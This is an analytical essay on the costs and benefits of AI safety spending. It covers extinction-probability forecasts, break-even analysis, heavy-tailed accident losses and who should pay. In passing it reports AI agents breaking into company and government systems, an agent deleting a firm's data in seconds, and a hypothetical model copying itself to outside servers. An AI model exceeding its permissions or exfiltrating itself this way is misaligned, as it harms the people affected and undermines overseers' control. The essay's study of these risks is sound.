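Jones's model uses the chance of extinction over ten years. A straight line between the 2026 panel's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 0.8% by 2036 for the experts and 0.3% for the superforecasters. If AI advances rapidly, the experts' figure is about 2.2%. All three figures are below 2.4%, the point at which Jones's equation begins to justify any spending when all ten years of cost are included. They are also estimates for an event much milder than extinction. Hubinger's 10% would justify spending 15.8% of GDP a year. Whether a budget of that size is justified therefore depends on whose forecast is used.

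The choice of probability matters much less for a small budget. The panel defines a catastrophe as killing at least a tenth of people worldwide. If it kills a tenth of Americans, the superforecasters' 0.3% probability gives each American about a 0.03% chance of dying in it by 2036. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a $10 billion programme is worth its cost if it removes about 3% of that risk. With the experts' 0.8% probability, it needs to remove about 1%.

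A funder who can't decide between the two groups of forecasters has to combine their estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 1.5%. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected loss if the funder thinks each group is equally likely to be right. Even a funder who gives the worried group only a one in ten chance of being right gets a weighted average of 2.1%. High estimates therefore dominate the result unless the funder is nearly certain that they are wrong.

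Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, objects to relying on averages when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from an out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks it more likely than not that the true figure is below 3%. This describes the uncertainty fairly, but a funder who ignores the less likely cases where the risk is high leaves out most of the expected loss.

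### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not use estimates of the probability of an AI existential catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

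- Past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no earlier event resembles extinction by AI. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.
- A theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Nobody has an equivalent theory of technological progress and governance.
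- Personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess unless past cases or a theory support it.

Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not make existential risk easy to estimate. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems, while people are worried about future ones.

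A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can accurately estimate the probability of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. An observer would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with 95% confidence under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The logarithmic rule also heavily penalizes forecasters for giving almost no chance to something that then happens, so rounding up is safer for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting.

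These are good reasons to distrust a figure like 5%, but they don't support a figure like 0.001%. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary if nobody could estimate the risk. Their answer is that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict other people's freedom. That is a strong argument against a ban on releasing open models, but a weaker one against a research grant, which costs taxpayers money without forbidding anything. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

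A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to set a budget. If it turns down a $10 billion programme, it acts as though the programme would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by less than about 1 in 65,000, the break-even point on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions. If it funds the programme, it acts as though the effect is larger. Either choice implies a limit on the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the effectiveness of spending, and the government has no better evidence for that limit than forecasters have for their estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, adds that explicit probabilities let people check who was right. This works for forecasts of AI progress, which can be checked every year, but not for forecasts of extinction.

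Another reader of the essay raised a problem with the spending calculation. Jones's formula starts from the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, but forecasters usually estimate the risk that remains after the safety work they expect people to do. Someone may give a low figure because they expect companies and governments to spend heavily, and it would be circular to use that figure as a reason to spend less. Analysts can calculate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody intervened, but there is no such baseline for AI because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a product.

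*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, criticizes the choice of event whose probability people are estimating. It argues that the debate has concentrated on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglected plausible catastrophes in which people misuse AI. It cites a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that an AI could secretly make enough greenhouse gas to heat the planet until everyone died. The essay questions why an AI able to do that couldn't make more warheads.

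The case for spending to prevent catastrophe depends less on extinction than the essay's title suggests. An event that kills a billion people would kill about an eighth as many as extinction, so if it is eight times as likely, the expected loss of people now alive is the same. The argument from future generations depends more on extinction, because a world that loses a billion people can recover.

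### What safety spending removes

Jones assumed a figure for the effectiveness of spending. He probably could not have measured it, because nobody can observe a catastrophe rate falling as research grows.

The economist Li Gan treats the missing number as the main problem. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly danger of an irreversible loss of control is

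λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·exp(−S)

where F is how capable the AI is and Ḟ is how fast it improves. h(F) is the danger of operating an AI at that level, and k(F)·Ḟ is the danger of moving to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the danger. Nobody knows how quickly research adds to S.

In this model, slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which lengthens the exposure to existing systems. If safety research produces no knowledge in the extra time, the slowdown raises the total risk.

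Gan then asks when a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly danger and a limit on delay, without knowing how productive safety research will be. He takes his numbers from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. By these estimates, going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the regulator can allow 12 months of delay.

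1. Without safety knowledge, operating the final system would be 57 times as dangerous per month as the limit allows, so research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times.
2. With all computing power on safety, and research as productive as Gan's central case, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The company has 30 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as in the central case, no policy can keep both promises.

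One policy that works puts all computing power into safety for a year and then repeats the original development path. Computing power quadruples during that year, so capability research then needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. Both promises hold as long as research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

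The central case is also a judgement. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict outside assessment of the companies would lower the risk from 75% to 40%, and Gan chose the research productivity that gives this result if the regime amounts to a 12-month pause. At that productivity, a month of research at a company's usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger, and a year removes 64%.

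Jones is far more pessimistic. In his baseline, spending a whole year of US output, about $30 trillion, removes only a quarter of the total risk. Three companies that each spent 5% of a computing budget like Anthropic's would together spend about $2 billion a year, based on Tom's Hardware's estimate of that budget. Even if their budgets were ten times as large by the time Gan's scenario begins, Gan would be assuming that a dollar of research achieves more than a thousand times as much as Jones assumes. The comparison is rough, partly because half of the learning in Gan's model needs no dedicated computing power. But a gap this size is enough to determine whether a programme is excellent or wastes nearly all its money, and no experiment has narrowed it.

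Safety spending may also have no effect or increase the risk. Methods that make AI easier to control also make it more useful, which can speed up development. A company may release a system it would otherwise have held back because the system passed a weak safety test. Costly limits in one country could lead others to take more risks, a danger that the economist Judith Chevalier raises in *Existential AI risk* (2025). A funder can include such outcomes in the calculation. If a programme has a 60% chance of removing 1% of the risk, a 30% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of raising the risk by 2%, it removes 0.4% of the risk on average. Jones's equation does not allow for spending that increases the risk.

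Evidence about how productive research is would itself be valuable. If the regulator in Gan's scenario knew that research was as productive as in the central case, the company could keep both promises after 7.5 months of learning instead of 12, and customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value instead of 13%.

### Pascal's mugging

Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments about existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of an eternity in hell makes it rational to believe in God. Philosophers usually discuss a version without infinities, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007 and Nick Bostrom wrote up as a dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for a man's wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow, by magic, with an immense number of happy days. The man thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that this is true.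 The mugger raises the number of days until even that chance of getting them is worth more than the wallet. If the man always chooses the highest expected value, and his doubts don't grow as fast as the promises, he hands over the wallet.

An argument for AI safety takes this form if it depends on a tiny probability and an enormous number of future people. For example, if the future could contain 10^40 lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would be worth 10^20 lives, far more than any other use of the money could save.

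One proposed solution is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The difference shows how arbitrary the threshold is. Buffon's rule would also let an airline ignore a one-in-a-million chance of a crash on each flight, even if it ran ten million flights a year and could expect about ten crashes. The result also depends on how people describe a risk. A 1% chance of disaster counts, but if someone divides it into 200 separate scenarios with a 1 in 20,000 chance each, Buffon's rule ignores them all.

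Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must accept at least one of three unpalatable things: giving up a sure good, however great, for a tiny chance of something enormously better; passing up gains of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk; or denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

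In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the astronomical values themselves. He considers a world where each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. If people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, the gain is f × v, which doesn't depend on r. With a 10% risk per century, humanity can expect the value of nine more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to ten. With a 1% risk, the figure rises from 99 to 100. The gain is one century's value in both cases because humanity still faces the same risk in every later century.

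To assign an astronomical value to reducing the risk, someone has to believe that the risk is high now but will soon be very low for a very long time. Some longtermists believe this and think that well-designed AI could bring about the drop. Thorstad replies that this belief needs a strong argument of its own. In *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he adds that published estimates often treat a cut in this century's risk as a cut in the risk over all of time, leave out other dangers that could end humanity later, and assume that populations will grow to the largest size that resources allow.

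A 1% risk that AI kills everyone is too large to be a case of Pascal's mugging. It is a hundred times Buffon's threshold, and people routinely pay to avoid much smaller risks of death. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of extinction by AI within a century at 99.9%, still saves for retirement because he would rather not be poor in the remaining 0.1% of cases, according to Ημέρα's *Σύνταξη ή Αποκάλυψη;* (2026). The loss isn't astronomical either if the calculation counts only people now alive. Thorstad's objections therefore weaken only the version of the catastrophe case that depends on trillions of future lives.

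The effect of a single grant is much smaller than 1%. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, a $10 million grant breaks even if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65 million. Ignoring effects that small is a mistake, because a thousand such grants add up to a $10 billion programme. The main difficulty is telling whether a grant lowers the chance by 1 in 65 million or not at all.

### What asteroid defence suggests

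Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because the probability of catastrophe and the effect of spending are both much better known than they are for AI. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid. Chevalier, discussing Jones's paper, worked out how much the United States seems to value a life when it pays for asteroid defence.

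She puts the annual chance of an impact fatal to the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that NASA's programme has halved it. Over ten years that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 lives on average in a population of 340 million. At a generous cost estimate of $3 billion, the country paid about $0.75 million per life saved, a tenth of her $7.5 million benchmark. Most other countries spend almost nothing on this risk.

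The estimate of a tenth is less reliable than it looks. Of the 2.4 in a million, 1 comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, and Chevalier counts a hit anywhere in the country as killing every American. Without those impacts, the cost rises to about $1.2 million a life. The rest comes from impacts that NASA associates with a possible collapse of civilisation, and if one of those killed only one American in six, the country would already be paying the full $7.5 million a life. But Chevalier counts only ten years of benefits from a reduction she calls permanent. Counting 50 years would make the spending look too low again, by a factor of five.

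If the shortfall is real, free-riding between countries doesn't explain it. An asteroid programme protects everyone, so each country has a reason to let others pay, but Chevalier counted only American lives, and protecting those alone would have justified spending more. She suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Public indifference is an unlikely reason, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 poll she cites thought NASA should stay out of asteroid defence.

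A defender of the calculation can't simply dismiss this evidence, because the value of a statistical life is also estimated from people's behavior. But workers who accept dangerous jobs for extra pay bear the risk personally and can often learn about it from colleagues who have had accidents, whereas members of Congress have no experience of an asteroid destroying a city. The response to Covid-19 also suggests that spending follows visible deaths more closely than expected deaths.

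The asteroid budget is therefore better evidence of a mistake in the spending than of a mistake in the calculation. It gives little reason to value a life lost in a rare disaster at a tenth of a life lost on the road. But it does give a reason to doubt that better estimates of AI risk would raise budgets by themselves, because governments have had good estimates of asteroid risk for years and most still spend nothing on it.

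## The calculation that starts from ordinary failures and accidents

The reliability case starts from harm that AI systems already cause. Ordinary failures happen often, so a company can count them, add up what they cost and see whether a change made them rarer. Nobody can do that with extinction. In its simplest form, the yearly benefit of a safety programme is

(failures avoided × average cost of a failure) + value of new uses

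where the new uses are tasks that people give to AI only once they can trust it.

Companies could find the number of failures and their cost in their own records, but they have little reason to publish them.

### The value of new uses

If an agent saves a company $50 in wages per task and each failure costs $10,000, the agent is worth using only when it fails less than once in 200 tasks ($50 ÷ $10,000 = 0.5%). At a failure rate of 1%, the expected loss is $100 per task, so the company leaves the work to its staff. If research lowers the rate to 0.4%, the expected loss falls to $40 and the company gains $10 per task, or $10 million a year on a million tasks.

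The research prevented no failures, because the company wasn't using the agent before. It led to 4,000 new failures a year, which cost $40 million, but saved $50 million in wages. Better reliability can therefore be worth paying for even when it increases the number of failures.

The policy memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, from the Federation of American Scientists, uses both parts of the formula. It warns that unpredictable failures reduce beneficial uses of AI and could endanger public safety as AI spreads into medicine, finance and the military. It also cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and predicts that this lack of trust will slow adoption.

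A poll about trust is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. People may distrust AI because they fear for their jobs or their privacy, and fewer errors would not reassure them. Some organisations also adopt AI before they can control it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson's 2026 paper for the American research institute RAND, cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only a fifth of the companies had a mature system for governing them. In companies that have adopted AI without such control, better reliability would mostly reduce failures in existing uses.

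### How reliability differs from average accuracy

An agent's accuracy is the share of tasks it gets right. Reliability also depends on which tasks it gets wrong, whether it gets the same task right every time, how serious the failures are, and whether anyone notices them in time. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former engineer in refining and chemicals, describes reliability engineering as the long-term management of risk from equipment failure. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.) Reliability engineers use statistics, but they also investigate near misses and plan maintenance. A near miss doesn't lower an agent's accuracy score, but it may reveal the cause of the next accident.

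Small differences in accuracy become large ones over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and it can't correct them. With 99.9% accuracy per step, this rises to 90%, and with 99.99%, to 99%. Agents with these three accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

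Two agents with the same accuracy can also need different precautions. Suppose one always succeeds at 90% of its tasks and always fails at the other 10%, while a second has a 10% chance of failing any task on each attempt. If testers run every task eight times, the first agent gets all eight attempts right on 90% of the tasks, and the second on 43%. A company can learn which tasks the first agent can't do and give them to people. It can't do that with the second agent, which might fail at any task, but it can run each task three times and take the majority answer, which raises the accuracy to 97%. That works for a calculation but not for an action like deleting a database, where a single mistaken attempt does the damage.

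An agent that fails less often can still lose more money if each failure does more damage. If an agent fails at 1% of its tasks and each failure costs $20, its failures cost an average of 20 cents a task. An agent that fails at only 0.1% of its tasks but does $5,000 of damage each time costs an average of $5 a task, 25 times as much. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data might have had an excellent average success rate.

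In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development and cybersecurity, with capabilities doubling every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. Those trends measure how difficult a task AI can do, not how often it fails at an easy one.

Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that AI agents broke into hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia this year. The agents came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks the agents carried out, and the number of breaches may overstate the number of faulty agents, because one agent can breach many systems.

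The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) attributes most of the recent incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering. It argues that companies can reduce such flaws with well-known practices, such as sandboxes (isolated environments for running software) and continuous monitoring, and adds that newer models often do better than older ones on safety benchmarks. If the editorial is right, money spent on preventing these failures could achieve a great deal. The argument for funding research is weaker, though, because companies that ignore known precautions mainly need to adopt them.

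### Break-even analysis

Nobody knows in advance how many failures a research programme will prevent, so nobody can calculate its benefit directly. Break-even analysis works backwards from the cost instead. The analyst chooses a kind of harm, puts a monetary value on one case of it, and divides the cost of the programme by that value. The result is the number of cases the programme would have to prevent to be worth its cost. Readers can then judge whether it could plausibly prevent that many.

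Jackson and David Frelinger took this approach in their 2025 report *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. They considered what must be true for preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to be worth the cost, according to RAND's topic page on the September 11 attacks. Their scenarios are based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, and the damage in them ranges from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson writes in the 2026 paper that even the largest of these incidents would fall well short of a national or global catastrophe.

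Another study used break-even analysis to assess whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be worthwhile. It applied various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks.

One way to judge a $10 billion programme is to compare its cost with that of the outage that the security company CrowdStrike caused in 2024, when a faulty update crashed Windows computers running its software. Staff had to repair the machines by hand, and the disruption reached airlines and infrastructure. Jackson cites estimates that the outage cost US firms more than $5 billion and about $13 billion worldwide.

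| Benefit | Value | Needed to repay $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing a death | $10 million each | 1,000 deaths |
| Preventing an outage like CrowdStrike's, US firms only | $5 billion each | 2 outages |
| Preventing the same outage, all countries | $13 billion each | 1 outage |
| Increasing AI benefits of $1 trillion | $10 billion for each 1% | 1% |

A programme can reach the $10 billion total by combining these gains. For example, it could gain $3 billion from preventing 300 deaths, $2.5 billion from halving the cost of one outage to US firms, and $4.5 billion from increasing the $1 trillion of benefits by 0.45%.

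These thresholds rise under more realistic assumptions. A research programme takes time to have any effect. If the outages it prevents are ten years away, an annual discount rate of 3% raises the number needed from two to about 2.7, and a rate of 7% raises it to about 3.9. Research also rarely prevents an outage outright. A programme that makes each one 10% less likely prevents two outages only if 20 would otherwise have happened.

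The threshold also looks easier to meet when it is stated as an extra 1% rather than an extra $10 billion. A programme's supporters would have to show that the programme, rather than ordinary improvement in AI products, produced that gain. The programme could also have costs outside its budget. If it led to testing rules that delayed AI benefits of $1 trillion a year by four days, and nothing made up for the lost time, the delay would cost about $11 billion.

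The CrowdStrike outage shows how expensive a software accident can be, but it wasn't an AI failure, so it doesn't show that AI research would have prevented it. A supporter of the programme still has to argue that AI will cause accidents of this size and that research will make them less common.

The method works for the catastrophe case too. A 1 in 330,000 chance of all 330 million Americans dying amounts to a thousand expected deaths, so a $10 billion programme also breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by that much. This looks much easier to achieve than the 1 in 65,000 reduction that follows from Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions. Theirs is larger because they use a lower value of life, discount it over ten years, and assume that the catastrophe kills five ninths of the population.

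CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), the US office for testing advanced AI, would repay its regular annual appropriation of $10 million by preventing just one death a year. $10 billion would cover that appropriation for a thousand years. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* (2026) compares the office with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, publishes the data, and sets standards to save lives and reduce the cost of crashes. The AI office has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether it prevents anything.

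Fist and colleagues use a related test for policies that prepare for AI that automates AI research. One requirement is that a policy should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the severe risks prove unlikely. Requiring clear benefits amounts to a break-even test with the probability of catastrophe set close to zero. The low-cost option is much easier to meet, because a policy can be cheap without achieving anything.

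### Why incident counts are not costs

Databases of AI incidents are an obvious source for the number of failures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, from which Jackson takes several examples. An entry from March 2026 covers AI-assisted code changes that caused major outages at Amazon. Another, from 2024, covers a false accusation of vandalism that the chatbot Grok spread about the basketball player Klay Thompson. Each is one entry, although the losses from the outages and from the false accusation are likely to be very different.

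A rising count of reported failures doesn't necessarily mean that AI is becoming less reliable. If agents are given three times as many tasks in a year while their failure rate halves, the number of failures still rises by half. The count may also rise because journalists are paying more attention, or because a new law requires companies to report accidents they used to keep quiet. Mistakes that companies find and fix privately may never appear in a database.

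The definition of an incident also matters, because one fault that affects 300 companies could count as one incident or as 300. Some laws on frontier AI define a critical incident or risk using thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that he and his co-authors use the same thresholds for a major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Under these thresholds, a thousand accidents that cost $50 million each would do $50 billion of damage, but none would be large enough to count. The two thresholds are also inconsistent at the usual value of $10 million per life, since 50 deaths would come to $500 million, half the damage threshold.

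To turn a count of incidents into a cost, an analyst needs the size of each loss, including lost working time and harm to customers. An average from past incidents is enough only if those incidents are typical of future ones. That assumption is reasonable for small, frequent mistakes but poor when a few very large accidents make up much of the total.

### Large losses from ordinary causes

Economists call losses heavy-tailed when they are so unequal that a few very large events make up much of the total. A common model is the Pareto law, in which the chance that an incident costs more than x is

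(m/x)^a

where m is the smallest loss counted and a is an exponent. The lower the exponent, the more common very large losses are. If a is greater than 1, the worst fraction q of incidents causes q^(1 − 1/a) of the total loss. With an exponent of 1.2, the worst 1% therefore causes 0.01^(1/6), or 46%. With an exponent of 2 it causes 0.01^(1/2), or 10%.

The following figures assume that the smallest incident costs $10,000. The exponents are illustrations, not measurements of AI incidents.

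| | Exponent 1.2 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $17,800 | $14,100 |
| Average loss | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Share of the total from the worst 1% | 46% | 10% |
| Loss that one incident in a million exceeds | $1 billion | $10 million |

The typical incident costs nearly the same in both columns, so someone who has seen only a few dozen incidents could hardly tell which column they came from. But with the lower exponent, the average is three times as high and the one-in-a-million accident is a hundred times as large.

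With an exponent of 1.2, a programme that prevented all but the worst 1% of incidents could leave almost half of the loss in place. A funder who judged it by the number of incidents prevented would consider it a near-complete success. Limiting the damage from the largest accidents might be worth as much as preventing all the others.

Past records can also make the expected loss look too small. With the lower exponent, 1.2, a tenth of the expected loss comes from incidents that cost more than $1 billion, but only one incident in a million is that large. A database of 10,000 incidents has about a 1% chance of containing one. The average is also very sensitive to the exponent. Lowering it from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the average loss from $60,000 to $110,000, and at 1 or below the formula gives an infinite average. Real losses have an upper limit, but it may be far above anything in the records.

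The reliability case also relies on uncertain estimates, though less than the catastrophe case does. Frequent, small failures provide plenty of data, but much of the spending this case justifies may depend on accidents too rare to have happened yet. Extrapolating from small failures to human extinction would be even less reliable than extrapolating to those accidents, because the causes of extinction may have little in common with the causes of a deleted database.

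An ordinary mistake can cause a very large loss if many organisations depend on the same system. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of an AI failure this year, and the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one, and the chance that more than 25 will is tiny. If the companies all use the same model and fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but 1,000 simultaneous failures may cost far more than 100 times as much as ten, because repair staff would be overwhelmed and customers would have no working competitor to turn to.

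### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have serious accidents however good their safety devices are. He identified two features that make this likely. Interactive complexity means failures can combine in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators struggle to understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack in time or capacity, so a problem spreads before anyone can respond. Safety measures can also add to the danger. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986, for example, began with a safety test that the night shift was badly prepared to run.

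Jackson applies this to AI in four steps:

1. Companies and governments are putting AI agents into systems that are already complex and tightly coupled, such as power grids and supply chains.
2. Agents behave unpredictably and act faster than people can follow, which makes failures harder to anticipate and stop.
3. Damaging accidents will therefore keep happening, even if people take precautions.
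4. These accidents will cost money year after year, and the value of AI is what remains once those costs have been subtracted.

The PocketOS incident fits the first two steps on a small scale. A credentials mismatch, a missing confirmation step and badly placed backups were ordinary weaknesses, and together they let an agent destroy a company's data in nine seconds.

The Korea Times and Perrow seem to disagree about whether such accidents are preventable, but both can be partly right. After an accident, investigators can usually identify a flaw that someone could have fixed, but Perrow argues that nobody can identify every dangerous combination of flaws beforehand. His argument doesn't establish how often accidents will happen, since they could be inevitable whether they occur once a week or once a century. Safety spending can greatly reduce that rate even if it can never bring it to zero.

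If prevention has limits, some of the money should go to resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm. Jackson's example is an agent that mistakenly orders a part thousands of times instead of once. A limit on the number of orders an hour would contain the damage without anyone having to know why the agent went wrong. Other measures he suggests include:

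- giving agents narrow permissions and a way for people to stop them;
- keeping manual or older systems that still work without AI;
- letting data centres shut down one faulty AI system without cutting off all the others.

Such measures make large accidents smaller, which matters most when losses are heavy-tailed. But Jackson notes that some of the most valuable uses of AI depend on tight coupling and fast reactions, so adding slack would reduce the benefits from new uses, which are part of the reliability case.

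How much all this is worth depends on how the costs of AI compare with its benefits. Jackson describes four possible futures, in which AI brings a large net benefit, a small net benefit, a small net cost or a large net cost. He compares the country or company that gets advanced AI first with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5% lower. In the two futures where the net benefit or cost is small, the runner-up eventually ends up better off than the leader.

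Jackson gives no amounts for the benefits and costs, but made-up numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose AI brings the winner $100 billion a year in benefits and $95 billion in costs, for a net gain of $5 billion. The runner-up starts five years later with the same benefits but costs 5 percent lower, at $90.25 billion, so it gains $9.75 billion a year. The winner is $25 billion ahead by then, but the runner-up narrows the gap by $4.75 billion a year and catches up after a little over five years. If the winner's costs were $103 billion instead, it would lose $3 billion a year while the runner-up gained about $2 billion.

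The result depends on accident costs being nearly as large as the benefits. If accidents cost only $10 billion a year, a 5% saving is worth $500 million a year, while the winner's five-year lead is worth $450 billion, so the runner-up would need 900 years to catch up. Jackson says incidents so far have had relatively modest costs and have mostly hurt the people or organisations that caused them, which fits the most favourable of his four futures. In that future, better risk management is still worth paying for if it costs less than it saves, but it won't decide who benefits most from AI.

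Besides failures, Jackson's costs also include crime that uses AI, unrest over lost jobs, and AI systems that cause harm deliberately. A deepfake that deceives a bank's customers may come from a system that works exactly as its user intended. Someone arguing for safety spending on reliability grounds therefore can't count all of Jackson's cost as preventable by better reliability.

### Small harms that accumulate

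Jackson adds up the costs of many incidents, each far too small to count as a catastrophe. Another argument is that small harms can interact and together cause a catastrophe. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this accumulative risk, and contrasts it with a sudden, decisive event such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes a similar "slow-moving catastrophe" that does not require superintelligence. He compares it to climate change and points to effects that he thinks have already begun, including damage to mental well-being from social media, distrust of elections, greater inequality and the disruption of journalism. As these get worse, societies could lose the institutions and agency that people need to live meaningful lives, and could become less able to respond to another pandemic or to climate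 change.

An ordinary sum of costs doesn't account for the important possibility that damage weakens the ability to recover. Suppose a country's institutions start with a strength of 100 and stop functioning properly below 50. If AI-related harms remove 6 points a year and people restore 4, the institutions reach 50 after 25 years. Reducing the harm by a third, to 4 points a year, prevents the decline, while reducing it by a sixth only delays reaching 50 from year 25 to year 50. In such a case, we can't calculate the value of a safety programme by multiplying the number of incidents by their average cost, because most of the loss comes from crossing the threshold.

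But nobody knows where such a threshold is, or whether there is one. Institutions can also adapt, and a decline in trust may have causes unrelated to AI. Jonathan Welburn, another of the RAND researchers, fears a collapse in which the owners of AI hold all the wealth and make all the decisions, but he expects it to be temporary, even if the harm lasts for generations. That would be an enormous disaster but not an existential catastrophe, which is permanent by definition.

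Accumulative risk supports spending to reduce everyday harms as a way of preventing catastrophe, but it doesn't always support spending on reliability. Fewer outages would help preserve trust in hospitals or public services that use AI, but a system that produces convincing political propaganda would do more damage if it became more reliable.

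## Which safety work companies would pay for anyway

Reliable AI is worth more to customers than unreliable AI, so the companies that sell it have a reason to improve it without help from governments or foundations. This is the main objection to using the reliability case as an argument for public or charitable money. It has four steps:

1. Fewer failures make an AI product more valuable to its customers, so the company that sells it can recover the cost of preventing them.
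2. Companies pay for work whose cost they can recover.
3. Public or charitable money for such work mostly replaces money that companies would have spent.
4. The reliability case therefore gives governments and charities little reason to spend.

The objection is about who should pay, so a company deciding how much to spend on its own product can accept every step of the argument and still find the reliability case convincing.

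### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Suppose a coding agent's mistakes cost its users $50 million a year, and a $10 million fix would halve that. The fix would save users $25 million a year, so the company could raise its prices enough to pay for it. Now suppose the agent also breaks into strangers' computers, costing them another $50 million a year. Halving that loss is worth just as much, but the strangers buy nothing from the company, so it can't charge them for the improvement. Their loss is an externality, a cost that decision-makers don't count because it falls on people outside the transaction.

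*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the same distinction between accidents that harm customers and accidents that harm third parties, such as a model still in testing copying itself to outside servers and committing cybercrimes. Buyers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, so companies have a reason to protect customers even without lawsuits. That pressure is weaker when buyers can't judge the danger. Trout thinks consumers can judge the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly well, because reviewers and public benchmarks report how often chatbots make things up. A business that uses agents throughout its systems has a much harder time foreseeing what could go wrong.

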